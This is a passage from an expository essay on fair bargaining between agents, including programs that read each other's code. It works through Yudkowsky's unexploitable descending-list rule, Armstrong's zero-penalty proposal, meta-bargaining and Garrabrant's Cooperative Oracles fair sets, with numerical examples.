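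Suppose that B can no longer defect while A cooperates. B loses deals such as (9, 14), which none of the four solutions would have chosen, and its best gain falls from 10⅔ to 8. The Nash solution stays at (12⅔, 11), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (13.9, 9.1), which leaves B with almost one unit less than before. Someone who thinks that unchosen deals are irrelevant will find this absurd, while someone who thinks that B's prospects have become worse will find it reasonable. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that a solution meeting Nash's other conditions can't satisfy both independence and monotonicity, so no such solution will please both people.

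Another candidate is an equal-loss solution, discussed by Rachmilevitch, in which both agents fall short of their best possible outcomes by the same amount. Here that solution is about (13.1, 10.4). Equal gains and equal sacrifices both sound fair, but they lead to different deals.

Reasonable disagreement about fairness has limits. All five solutions give A between 12 and 13.6, although A could in principle get anything from 8 to 17⅓. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, is less equal and leaves its worse-off player with less, so no impartial standard favours it. Rachmilevitch suggests that, as a cautious first step, people who respect several solutions should give each player at least the smallest amount that any of those solutions would give them. With the four solutions in the table, A would get at least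 12 and B at least 9.6.

That still leaves every efficient deal between (12, 12) and (13.6, 9.6) open. Suppose A insists on the egalitarian solution and B on the utilitarian one. Their fair points differ by 1.6 in A's payoff and 2.4 in B's. If neither gives way, A gets 5.6 less than at its own fair point, and B gets 8 less than at its own.

### What people treat as fair

Experiments with people show that disagreement about fairness goes beyond the choice of a formula. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a first player who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible.

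People rarely play this way. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) reports an analysis of many such experiments in which the average offer was 40 percent of the sum and responders refused 16 percent of offers. The refusals are better evidence about fairness than the offers, because a proposer may offer 40 percent only out of fear that the responder will refuse a smaller offer, but a responder who refuses gives up money.

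Most early subjects came from industrial societies, which left open whether the results reflected human nature or local custom. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, tested this in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries and five continents, including three foraging societies and six that practise slash-and-burn horticulture. A second round of fieldwork raised the number of societies to 23. According to de Jong and colleagues, the usual figures of 40 and 16 percent were not universal, but hardly anyone in any culture played as a purely selfish player would. So people in very different societies care about more than their own payoff, but they don't share a single standard for the split.

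A simple model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt shows how such standards can differ. In it, people dislike getting less than the other player, and a number α measures how strongly. A responder offered a share s of the sum values it at s − α(1 − 2s) and accepts if this is not negative, so s must be at least α/(1 + 2α). Someone with α = ½ refuses anything below 25 percent, and someone with α = 2 refuses anything below 40 percent. However large α is, the threshold never rises above half. Two people could therefore both be sincere and still refuse different offers, though the model doesn't explain where a person's α comes from.

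The ultimatum game is also an easy case. If we treat money as utility, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give an even split. The utilitarian solution allows any split that uses up the sum, because the total is always the same. People disagree about what is fair even in this game, and they have more reason to disagree in games where the solutions conflict.

### Conspicuous outcomes

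In a related experiment, two players each claim a share of a sum at the same time, and neither gets anything if the claims total more than the sum. Any pair of claims that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which one the players will reach. De Jong and colleagues report that people commonly settle on an even split.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this sort of success with the idea of a focal point, an agreement that stands out from the other possible ones. People can coordinate on it because each expects the other to notice it too. They don't have to agree that it is fair, as long as they both find it conspicuous.

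Stastny and colleagues argue that symmetric games have natural focal points, because some outcomes treat the players alike. If the two possible agreements are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players can toss a coin that both can see, and each expects 2½. An asymmetric game may have no such outcome. In the game they gave their learning agents, the options were worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). A coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of (3, 1½), the largest product of payoffs among the three. Each option and the coin toss can be defended on a respectable principle, and none of the three obviously stands out.

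In the game with the fine, (12, 12) stands out because both agents simply cooperate in every round, without a lottery, and this is true whatever units we use. The matching numbers are a weaker reason to notice it, because they depend on the units. Adding 4 to all of B's payoffs changes none of its choices, but the no-deal outcome becomes (8, 8) and (12, 12) becomes (12, 16). The deal with matching numbers is now the egalitarian solution, (13.6, 13.6), which was (13.6, 9.6) in the original units. In those units, (12, 12) might well work as a focal point for agents who mainly want to agree on something, though an A that regards (13.6, 9.6) as fair would have to give up 1.6 to accept it.

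## How can an agent accept an unfair bargain without rewarding unfairness?

An agent can accept a bargain it considers unfair without encouraging others to ask for more, as long as the other agent also gets less than it would have from a fair bargain. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The idea came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and he wasn't sure it was new.

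### When an agent may do worse than fair

At the workshop, Yudkowsky and his colleagues first tried to define what makes an agent unexploitable. They took the agent's notion of a fair outcome as given and set two conditions:

- The agent should get less than its fair outcome gives it only if the other agent also gets less than that outcome gives the other.
- If bargaining fails, the agent should get less than the Nash equilibrium gives it only if the same is true of the other agent.

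A considers (12, 12) the fair outcome, and the Nash equilibrium is the no-deal outcome, (8, 8). Suppose bargaining fails and B defects in every round, but A cooperates once. A gets 6 and B gets 11. The fairness condition allows this because both get less than 12, but the failed-bargaining condition forbids it because A gets less than 8 and B gets more. Yudkowsky notes that the definition also rules out giving in to blackmail. Paying a blackmailer leaves the victim worse off, and the blackmailer better off, than if the two had never dealt with each other.

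He then noticed that the definition allows bargains between the fair outcome and no deal. In his example, B thinks (11, 13) is fair. The game's payoffs can't produce that outcome, but (11, 12⅔) serves the same purpose. A can't accept (11, 12⅔), because B would then get 12⅔ by insisting and only 12 by agreeing with A.

But A can accept (10, 11). B gets 11, which is 1 less than it would have got by agreeing with A about what is fair, so B has gained nothing by insisting on its own view. B can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since A would have got 11 by agreeing with B and gets only 10. Neither agent thinks the bargain is fair, but both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal.

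The programs can reach (10, 11) with a lottery. They both cooperate throughout with probability 45 percent, play (9, 14) with probability 20 percent, and both defect throughout with probability 35 percent. A expects 5.4 + 1.8 + 2.8 = 10, and B expects 5.4 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 11.

Yudkowsky turns this into an informal rule for negotiators, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in the bargain you consider fair, and to make this clear to the other side. The loss can discourage B from asking for too much only if B knows about it beforehand. If B is a program that reads A's code, it will find this out, but A would have to tell a human negotiator.

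The rule doesn't specify how much B has to lose. A could accept (9, 11.9), where A loses 3 and B loses only 0.1 compared with (12, 12). Yudkowsky explicitly allows concessions in which the agent making them loses more than the other agent does. But A can't accept (9, 12), where B would lose nothing.

### The descending list

A will meet partners with many different ideas of fairness, so it needs more than one fallback. Yudkowsky suggests that each agent keep a list of acceptable outcomes that starts at its own fair point and gets worse for both agents with each step. In his example, the list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so each step lowers its owner's payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1. If the agents can't agree on any outcome, they get the no-deal outcome.

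With steps in the same proportion, A's list is (12, 12), (11, 11½), (10, 11), (9, 10½), (8, 10), which includes the (10, 11) from the earlier example. Near the bottom of the list, A has little reason to deal. At (8.1, 10.05), for example, A gains 0.1 over no deal and B gains 2.05. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent might stop its list well before the no-deal outcome if the terms become too lopsided.

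Two lists of separate outcomes could easily miss each other, because A's steps needn't match B's. A commenter on the post therefore replaced the list with a function, which gives the most that the other agent may get for each payoff of one's own. For A, the function that runs through the list above is

most that B may get = 12 − ½ × (12 − A's payoff).

The ½ is the penalty rate, which is how much B's permitted payoff falls for each unit by which A's payoff falls below 12. The function doesn't have to be a straight line, but it does have to rise, so that B can never get more by leaving A with less. (How steep it should be is a separate question. Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky with a version in which the rate is zero.)

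A's function limits how much B may get, and A accepts any outcome within that limit. B's function likewise limits what A may get. The deal is the best outcome that both functions allow. In a comment, Yudkowsky imagines two agents that simultaneously state which bargains they would each accept, then receive a Pareto-optimal bargain from the overlap.

Each program can read both functions and calculate the same outcome from them. Both then search for proofs about the same deal, so the searches can succeed.

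### A mild disagreement, worked through

Suppose A's fair point is (12, 12), B's is (11, 12⅔), and both use a penalty rate of one half. Write a for A's payoff and b for B's. The two conditions are

- A accepts if b ≤ 12 − ½(12 − a), which simplifies to b ≤ 6 + ½a
- B accepts if a ≤ 11 − ½(12⅔ − b), which simplifies to a ≤ 4⅔ + ½b

Neither agent accepts the other's fair point. A would let B have only 11½ at B's fair point, (11, 12⅔), and B would let A have only 10⅔ at A's fair point, (12, 12).

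We can find the deal by substituting the most that A allows B, 6 + ½a, into B's condition. This gives a ≤ 4⅔ + ½(6 + ½a), which simplifies to a ≤ 7⅔ + ¼a, so a can be at most 92/9, or about 10.2. The most A then allows B is 6 + ½ × 10.2, or about 11.1. The deal is therefore about (10.2, 11.1).

Of the outcomes that both agents accept, this one is best for each of them, so they have nothing left to bargain over once they have compared their functions. If the overlap had contained several efficient outcomes, some better for A and others better for B, the agents would have had to bargain again over which one to choose.

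The deal is wasteful because both agents would get more from either (12, 12) or (11, 12⅔). In this encounter, A would get 11 instead of 10.2 by giving in to B, and B would get 12 instead of 11.1 by giving in to A. They refuse because giving in to this partner would mean giving in to anyone built to make the same claim.

Still, both agents do much better with this deal than when each would accept only its own fair point, which left them with 8 each. A gains 2.2 over no deal, and B gains 3.1.

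*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalises Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an example in which both players want more than an equal share. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each thinks it fair to cooperate with only 90 percent probability while the other always cooperates. This would give the player 1.1 and the other 0.8, whereas full cooperation would give them 1 each. Each player therefore lets the other get at most 0.8, and lowers that limit by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1. Of the outcomes acceptable to both, one is best for both players, and it gives each about 0.77, roughly a quarter less than full cooperation would.

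### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

Now suppose B claims that (9, 14) is fair and keeps the same penalty rate. B's condition becomes a ≤ 9 − ½(14 − b), or a ≤ 2 + ½b. Combining this with A's condition gives a ≤ 5 + ¼a, so a can be at most 6⅔. The two functions cross at about (6.7, 9.3), but A has no reason to accept less than the 8 it can get by defecting in every round. Bargaining fails and both agents get 8.

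The same calculation for other claims along the Pareto frontier gives these results, with A's function fixed throughout:

| Fair point B claims | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | 12 | 12 |
| (11, 12⅔) | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| (10, 13⅓) | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| (9, 14) | 8 | 8 |

Each time B lowers A's supposed fair share by 1, B loses about 0.9, until the deal breaks down. The last claim that still leads to a deal is (9¾, 13½), which gives A 8 and B 10. If B asks for any more, its payoff drops from 10 to 8.

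B can't avoid this by writing a cleverer program, because A applies the same rule whatever B's code is. When A gets less than 12, it accepts only outcomes that give B at most 6 + ½a. When A gets more than 12, the frontier leaves less than 12 for B. So B can get at most 12, at A's fair point.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the idea to zero-determinant strategies, which let one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Extortionate versions make full cooperation the other player's best choice but leave that player with less than the extortioner. A's function also ties B's payoff to A's, but the line passes through the outcome A thinks is fair. A enforces this relationship by choosing which bargains to accept, so A doesn't need many rounds to do it.

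The threat of a smaller payoff discourages A from exaggerating too, since B's function limits what A can get. But A would do better against a sincere B by giving in, which raises the question of why A shouldn't relax its standards. Yudkowsky answers that an agent with a looser idea of fairness does worse on average against partners who might exploit it.

Whether A should keep (12, 12) as its fair point depends on how many of its partners are sincere. If A adopts (11, 12⅔) instead, it gets 11 from a sincere B rather than 10.2. But an opportunist who would have settled for (12, 12) now claims (11, 12⅔) too, and A gets 11 from it rather than 12. On these numbers, A should keep (12, 12) if fewer than nine in sixteen of its partners are sincere. Without a descending list, A would lose much more with each sincere partner by insisting on (12, 12), and should do so only if fewer than one in four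 were sincere.

### When two lists have nothing in common

When B claimed (9, 14), A couldn't have saved the bargain by making its own list more lenient. Under B's condition, A gets more than 8 only if B gets more than 12, so every deal worth making for A would reward B for its claim. Yudkowsky expects two agents to meet somewhere in the middle unless one of them has a "completely skewed" idea of fairness. In this game, (9, 14) combined with a penalty rate of one half is skewed enough to prevent that.

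*Cooperative Oracles* gives a condition that prevents such failures. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though these may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The deal is an outcome that belongs to every player's fair set and that no other such outcome improves on for everyone. *Cooperative Oracles* proves that the fair sets always overlap if, roughly, each player can respond to anything the others do without being exploited by its own standard. The acceptable responses also have to vary continuously with what the others do.

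The B that claims (9, 14) violates this condition. If A defects in every round, B can get at most 8, and B's function then allows A at most 6. But A gets at least 8 whatever B does, so no response satisfies B's standard. The milder B, whose fair point is (11, 12⅔), would allow A up to 8⅔ when B gets 8, so it can also defect in every round without considering itself exploited.

The formal version also handles more than two players. Each player has a set of outcomes it considers fair, and the deal must be in every player's set. But the overlap doesn't always have a single best outcome. The post gives the example of a player who always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it has cooperated. Its partner objects only if the cooperator gets more than the partner does. No outcome in the overlap is then better for one player without being worse for the other, and which one they get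 depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Why the list can't depend on the partner's claims

A may be tempted to make an exception when its ordinary list leads to a poor deal. For example, if B claims (10, 13⅓), they end up at (8.4, 10.2), although B would also accept (9, 11⅓), which is better for both. B would still get less than 12, so A might think the exception is harmless.

But A also deals with partners whose fair point is (11, 12⅔), and they get 11.1 under the ordinary list. If one of them claimed (10, 13⅓) instead, it would get 11⅓, while A's payoff would fall from 10.2 to 9. The new outcome would still satisfy the partner's real standard, since both agents get less than they would at (11, 12⅔). So A's generosity towards partners whose fair point really is (10, 13⅓) gives these partners a reason to exaggerate.

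This is why Yudkowsky warns against tailoring the list to the partner in a way that rewards skewed claims at one's own expense. A must choose its list before it sees what B considers fair. A can still reach different outcomes with different partners, as the table shows, but only because their lists meet A's at different points.

DiGiovanni describes a similar trap for AI systems that can make binding commitments. Suppose two such systems each demand 60 percent of a resource. Each could avoid a clash by promising to lower its demand if the two were incompatible. But that promise would give the other system an incentive to demand a lot, so both might prefer to make their demands unconditionally. A descending list avoids creating this incentive because A's concessions always leave B with less than B would have had by agreeing.

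An agent creates no perverse incentives if it falls back only to outcomes that are no better for its partner than if the partner had given in completely. DiGiovanni credits Yudkowsky with the underlying principle, though Yudkowsky's own rule is slightly stronger and requires the partner to do strictly worse.

### What the other agent can get elsewhere

The loss discourages B only if B is worse off overall, counting its costs and its dealings with others. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer who insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips. The seller agrees to the price but sells only half as many. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it ends up with all the paperclips at the lower price and gains by insisting.

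Suppose a buyer wants 100 paperclips and values each at 16 cents, and the seller thinks 10 cents is a fair price. At that price, the buyer gains 100 × 6 cents, or $6. If the buyer insists on 8 cents and the seller offers only 50 paperclips, the buyer gains 50 × 8 cents, or $4. This penalty is sufficient if there is only one seller. But if a second seller with the same policy sells the buyer another 50, the buyer gains $8 in total, more than at the fair price.

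To keep the buyer's total below $6, each shop could sell no more than 37 paperclips at 8 cents. With ten such shops on the street, each could sell only 7. A seller who doesn't know how many other shops there are can't tell how small to make the offer.

The same problem can arise between A and B. At (10.2, 11.1), B gets 0.9 less than it would by agreeing with A. But if the deal leaves B free to get an extra 1 from another partner, which it couldn't have done while cooperating fully with A, then B finishes with 12.1 and its claim has left it better off than agreeing would have. To prevent this, A would have to subtract that extra 1 from what it lets B have.

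### What the proposal takes for granted

The rule requires an agent to start from a point it considers fair, and it protects that point equally well whether or not it is reasonable. If A thought (14, 9) was fair and its partner thought (12, 12) was, and both used a penalty rate of one half, they would get (8, 8). A could follow the rule perfectly and still be greedy. Its only reason to be more modest is that its partners refuse to reward its greed.

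A also needs to know B's payoffs. If A believes that a deal gives B 11 when it really gives B 12½, A will accept a deal that rewards B for insisting. But A doesn't need to know how B's utilities compare with its own. If we double all of B's payoffs, the bargain at (10, 11) becomes (10, 22), which still gives B less than the 24 it would get at A's fair point. A's penalty rate doubles to 1 in the new units, but A accepts the same outcomes as before. How an agent compares utilities affects which point it considers fair, but once it has chosen that point, it only needs to compare each agent's payoffs with that same agent's other payoffs.

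The proposal also relies on readable code, which lets B see that A won't reward an exaggerated claim. DiGiovanni and colleagues make similar assumptions in their work on bargaining between programs. Their players know all the payoffs, can read each other's code precisely and have already chosen to let programs act for them. The researchers leave relaxing the last two assumptions to future work.

If B couldn't read A's list, A's penalty would still lower B's payoff, but B might not expect it. B could claim (9, 14), hoping that A would accept anything above 8. If A followed Yudkowsky's rule instead, both would get 8, and B would discover too late that it could have had 12.

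## How much should the other side lose for disagreeing?

Yudkowsky's rule makes B lose something when it disagrees with A about what is fair, but it doesn't set the amount. Too large a penalty can prevent cooperation. When A and B both used a penalty rate of one half, their dispute over (12, 12) and (9, 14) ended in mutual defection. A lower rate would let them keep some of the gains from cooperating, and the lowest rate that doesn't reward B for its claim is zero.

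### Giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested a zero rate in a comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each agent names its fair point and gets the share that the *other* agent's fair point gives it. B thinks A deserves 9 and A thinks B deserves 12, so Armstrong's point for these two agents is (9, 12). Their programs can reach it with a lottery that selects (12, 12) with probability 10 percent, (9, 14) with probability 60 percent and (8, 8) with probability 30 percent.

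B now gets 12 whether it claims (12, 12), (11, 12⅔) or (9, 14). Only A's payoff changes, from 12 to 11 to 9. In the same way, A's fair point determines what B gets and has no effect on A's own payoff. Someone who built B to be greedy would gain nothing, and a sincere B gets what it would have got by giving in.

Armstrong argued that the agents can do no better than 9 for A and 12 for B if neither may get more than the other thinks is its fair share. Suppose both agents accept an outcome that gives B more than 12. A allows that only if A also gets more than 12. But B allows A more than 9 only if B gets more than 14, and no outcome gives A more than 12 and B more than 14. So B gets at most 12, and by the same reasoning A gets at most 9. If both agents impose a penalty, both get less than this. A's penalty pushes B below 12 because A gets less than 12, and B's penalty pushes A below 9 because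 B gets less than 14.

An agent's penalty can also lower its own payoff. Suppose B's penalty rate is 0.1. If A's rate is 0, A gets 8.8 and B gets 12. A's payoff falls to 8.77 if A's rate is 0.1 and to 8.70 if it is 0.3, because A's penalty lowers B's payoff and B's function then allows A less. The commenter who turned the descending list into a function noticed this and concluded that two unexploitable agents who chose their functions optimally would end up vanishingly close to Armstrong's point.

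### Bargaining over what is left

Armstrong's point, (9, 12), is wasteful because the agents could move to (9, 14) without lowering A's payoff, or to (12, 12) without lowering B's. Armstrong noted that they could still negotiate over such improvements, for example by each offering to move its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does the same.

Economists had been studying a closely related problem, called meta-bargaining, for decades when Yudkowsky asked whether his idea was already known. In meta-bargaining, the agents bring different solutions to the same bargaining problem, and a further procedure settles which deal they get. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit van Damme with introducing the problem in 1986. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure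 that runs in stages. Each stage improves the outcome the players fall back on if they disagree, and in the limit this outcome reaches the Pareto frontier.

A and B could try something similar by treating (9, 12) as their new no-deal outcome. The efficient deals that improve on it lie between their two fair points, so A and B would be bargaining over what they disagree about. If they used the Nash solution for this second round, they would settle on (10½, 13).

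That is the halfway compromise again, which rewards B for exaggerating. Any procedure that reliably returns A and B to the frontier has a similar problem, so if A wants B to gain nothing from its claim, A has to accept some of the waste.

### Harm that costs nothing

At Armstrong's point, B can take 3 units from A without giving up anything by claiming (9, 14) instead of (12, 12), or 3.9 units by claiming (8.1, 14.6). If B cares only about its own payoff, it is indifferent between these claims.

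One commenter thought this made Armstrong's proposal unworkable. An agent that gets the same payoff from two options might choose either, so A can't rely on B to choose the one that is better for A. The commenter thought A should assume that B will probably choose whatever hurts A most. Even if B means well, a slight error in its program or in the agents' communication could lead it to choose the option that is worse for A.

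The same commenter described two kinds of partner that would take advantage of this. A "pirate", named after a game-theory puzzle, picks whatever is best for itself and breaks ties by picking the worst option for the other agent. A "petty sadist" puts a small positive value on the other agent's losses, so it will accept a small loss of its own to cause them.

A positive penalty rate can deter both. If A uses a penalty rate r, B loses r units for each unit it takes from A. Suppose a petty sadist will give up as much as 0.05 units to make A lose one. At a rate of zero it claims (9, 14), because it loses nothing by doing so, but at a rate of 0.1 it would lose twice what the harm is worth to it. In general, a rate of r deters every partner that would give up less than r units to make A lose one. Any positive rate, however small, deters a pirate, because a pirate won't give up anything to harm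 A.

Even if B isn't a strange sort of agent, it could use its free choice as a threat, by announcing that it will claim (8.1, 14.6) unless A does what it wants. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that every system has the same weakness. Even if a random draw picks one agent to dictate the outcome, that agent could promise to be kinder in exchange for a favour. That is true, but a threat is more believable when B loses nothing by carrying it out.

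Armstrong's point also fails the strict test for exploitation. By A's standard, A gets 9 instead of a fair 12, while B gets the full 12 that A considers fair for B. By B's standard, B gets 12 instead of a fair 14, while A gets the full 9 that B considers fair for A. So each agent is exploited by its own standard, although neither has gained by it. Someone who only wants to remove the incentive to exaggerate can accept this outcome, but someone who worries about pirates can't.

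The critic of Armstrong's proposal admitted that punishing an agent for its view of fairness looks like "pure blackmail". He accepted it anyway, because an indifferent agent gives up nothing by complying and the punisher loses almost nothing by imposing the penalty. This defence works for pirates but is less convincing for a sincere B, which would have to abandon its own standard to avoid the penalty.

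### A very small penalty

A small penalty is enough to break a tie. At a rate of 0.01, A and B get about (8.98, 11.97), which is 0.02 less for A and 0.03 less for B than at Armstrong's point. B now does worse than if it had agreed with A, so the outcome passes the strict test, and a pirate no longer has a reason to take anything from A.

The critic therefore expected highly intelligent agents with perfect access to each other's decision procedures to use penalties close to zero and end up close to Armstrong's point. He thought a larger penalty makes sense when an agent has less trust in the other agent or in their communication. He called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation between agents who disagree about what is fair.

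To see what larger penalties cost, suppose A and B both use the rate r. A allows B at most 12 − r(12 − a), where a is A's payoff, and B allows A at most 9 − r(14 − b), where b is B's. Solving the two equations gives

- A gets 12 − (3 + 2r)/(1 − r²)
- B gets 14 − (2 + 3r)/(1 − r²)

as long as neither falls below the 8 it can get by defecting in every round.

| Penalty rate | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
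| 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 8.98 | 11.97 |
| 0.1 | 8.77 | 11.68 |
| 0.2 | 8.46 | 11.29 |
| 0.3 | 8.04 | 10.81 |
| above about 0.31 | 8 | 8 |

The losses are gradual up to 0.3. Just above that, a deal would give A less than 8, so A prefers no deal. A's payoff barely changes at that point, but B's drops from about 10.8 to 8.

The deal is fragile because A gains only 1 over no deal even at Armstrong's point, and B's penalty uses up this gain. If B imposed no penalty, A would get 9 whatever its own penalty rate, and the deal would fail only if A's rate were high enough to leave B with less than 8. If A imposed no penalty, A would reject the deal as soon as B's rate exceeded one half. B therefore has a selfish reason to penalize A lightly.

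When the agents disagree less about what is fair, they can penalize each other more and still reach a deal. If B's fair point is (11, 12⅔), the deal holds until both rates reach about 0.79.

These figures depend on the units in the payoff table. If both agents' rates are 0.1, doubling all of B's payoffs changes A's rate to 0.2 and B's to 0.05, so the agents can't agree to use the same rate without first choosing how to compare their utilities. Only a rate of zero stays the same in all units.

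### What soft partners do to everyone else

Yudkowsky also gave a reason for a penalty that applies to ordinary self-interested agents. He imagined a population in which most agents hold to a fair point but a few will accept an exploitative deal. If an agent loses nothing by exaggerating its claims to the firm majority, even one soft partner gives it a reason to exaggerate to everyone.

He didn't put numbers on the argument, but A and B's game supplies them. Suppose B must decide whether to claim (12, 12) or (9, 14), and assume the following:

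- B meets partners at random and has to make the same claim to all of them.
- Soft partners give B whichever of the two deals it claims.
- Firm partners hold to (12, 12) and use the same penalty rate as B.
- B's choice doesn't change how many partners are soft.

If B claims (12, 12), it gets 12 from every partner. If it claims (9, 14), it gets 14 from soft partners, but firm partners penalize it. At a rate of 0.1, the penalty leaves B with 11.68 from each firm partner, a loss of 0.32. Claiming (9, 14) is therefore better for B on average once soft partners make up more than 0.32/2.32, or about 14 percent, of the population.

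| Penalty rate | B gets from a firm partner by claiming (9, 14) | Share of soft partners above which the claim pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 11.97 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 11.68 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 11.29 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 10.81 | 37% |
| above about 0.31 | 8 | 67% |

At a zero rate, exaggerating raises an agent's average payoff however few soft partners there are. But if everyone exaggerates, two agents who each claim 14 for themselves will allot each other 9 and end up at (9, 9) instead of (12, 12). Suppose 1 percent of partners are soft. If everyone else makes fair claims, the first agent to exaggerate raises its average from 12 to 12.02. Once everyone else exaggerates too, their average is 9.05. An agent that went back to claiming (12, 12) would get only 9.03, so no agent has a reason to stop. Yudkowsky concluded that fair claims are not very stable when an agent can destroy the other's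 payoff without losing any of its own.

A rate of 0.1 prevents this slide. With 1 percent soft partners, the first agent to exaggerate would average 11.70 instead of 12. Exaggeration also doesn't become more attractive as it spreads. Against a partner that claims 14 for itself, an agent gets 8.77 if it holds to (12, 12) and 8.44 if it exaggerates too, so exaggerating again lowers its payoff by 0.32. The threshold share of soft partners therefore stays at 14 percent however many other agents exaggerate.

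Assuming that B uses the same rate as its partners overstates how effective the larger penalties are. An opportunist could claim (9, 14) but use a rate of zero itself, which would preserve its deals with firm partners. If those partners used a rate of one half, the opportunist would get 10½ from each of them instead of 8, and would gain from the claim once more than 43 percent of partners were soft. At a rate of 0.1 this hardly matters, because the threshold falls only from 14 to 13 percent.

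The assumption that B makes the same claim to everyone matters more. If B can read each partner's code before it chooses a claim, it can ask soft partners for (9, 14) and firm ones for (12, 12), and no penalty will stop it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one commenter worried that agents who adjust their idea of fairness to the population would be easy to exploit. Another replied that an agent could adjust it only in its own favour, to take advantage of partners who give way. Such an agent wouldn't be exploitable. Firm partners can protect themselves from it, but they can't protect soft partners.

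So a good rate depends on who the partners are. If the rate rises from 0 to 0.1, A loses 0.23 and B loses 0.32 every time they sincerely disagree, but exaggeration becomes unprofitable unless at least one partner in seven is soft. A rate above 0.31 deters more exaggeration, but leaves a sincere B no better off than with no deal. Another commenter wrote that a harsher penalty gives others a stronger incentive to accept one's own idea of fairness, while two agents who sincerely disagree are best off with a penalty of zero. That commenter thought zero was optimal if the agents had reliably committed to ignoring blackmail, but this doesn't solve the problem of the pirate, who isn't trying to extract anything.

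### Garrabrant's fair sets

A function with a penalty rate is one way to describe which outcomes an agent will accept. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant worked out a more general one with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon in the series of posts *Cooperative Oracles*. They wanted to know when agents with different ideas of fairness are sure to share an outcome they all accept.

Each player chooses a probability for each of its actions, and an outcome consists of everyone's choices. As before, a player's fair set contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the players look for the best outcome in every player's fair set.

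A fair set can't be just any set of outcomes. Each player must have a rule that takes an outcome and returns the choices the player would find acceptable in response to it. The outcome belongs to the player's fair set exactly when the player's own choice is already among those acceptable responses. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- It always returns at least one acceptable choice.
- If two choices are acceptable, so is any mixture of them.
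- If a series of outcomes approaches a limit, and acceptable responses to them approach a limit too, the second limit is an acceptable response to the first.

We can combine the players' rules into one rule that takes an outcome and returns every combination of acceptable responses. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani implies that a rule like this has a fixed point, meaning an outcome that is among the responses to itself. At such an outcome, every player is making a choice it finds acceptable, so the outcome belongs to every fair set.

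With two players and two actions each, we can draw the possible outcomes as a square. The horizontal axis shows how likely the first player is to cooperate, and the vertical axis shows the same for the second player. If each player has exactly one acceptable response to each choice by the other, the first player's responses form an unbroken curve from the bottom of the square to the top, and the second player's form one from left to right. The two curves must cross, and both players accept the outcome where they do.

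The proof that a best shared outcome exists is simpler. Take all the outcomes that everyone accepts and keep those that are best for the first player. Of these, keep the ones that are best for the second player, and so on. Nothing that everyone accepts can improve on what remains without hurting someone. (This favours the first player, but it is only a way of proving that a best outcome exists.)

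The agents can have a deal even when the condition fails. If A defects in every round, A gets at least 8. A B with penalty rate r then allows A at most 9 − 6r, so B has an acceptable response only if r is at most one sixth. A rate of 0.2 is above that limit, but the agents still have a deal there, with payoffs of (8.46, 11.29). Garrabrant's result guarantees an overlap for small penalties but doesn't settle whether there is one for larger penalties.

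### Three examples

Garrabrant's examples all use a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. When the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first gets 2q − p on average and the second gets 2p − q.

In the first example, each player considers itself exploited if the other gets more than it does. The first player therefore accepts outcomes where p ≤ q, and the second accepts those where q ≤ p, so both accept an outcome only if p = q. They then get p each, and the best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives them 1 each. Mutual defection is also in both fair sets, so the players must also choose the best outcome that the sets share.

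The second example is the one in which each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. With their penalty rate of 0.1, the first player accepts an outcome if

0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p)),

which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. The second player's condition is the same with p and q swapped. The best outcome for both has p = q = 23/30, so each gets about 0.77.

Armstrong's point would give them 0.8 each, since that is what each thinks the other deserves. Each player loses 0.23 compared with full cooperation, 0.2 from the disagreement itself and 0.03 from the penalty. Lowering the penalty can recover at most 0.03, and the players would have to ask for less to recover the rest.

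In the third example, one player always cooperates, and the choice among the best shared outcomes is arbitrary. The payoffs, with the partner's first, are (1, 1) if the partner also cooperates and (2, −1) if it defects. Both players accept these outcomes and every mixture of them, so the arbitrary choice could leave the cooperator with anything from −1 to 1.

A commenter suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the outcomes that remain. Garrabrant replied that the proof relies on each player being able to rule out outcomes by its own actions, which they can't do once the choice is limited to the best shared outcomes.

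### More than two players

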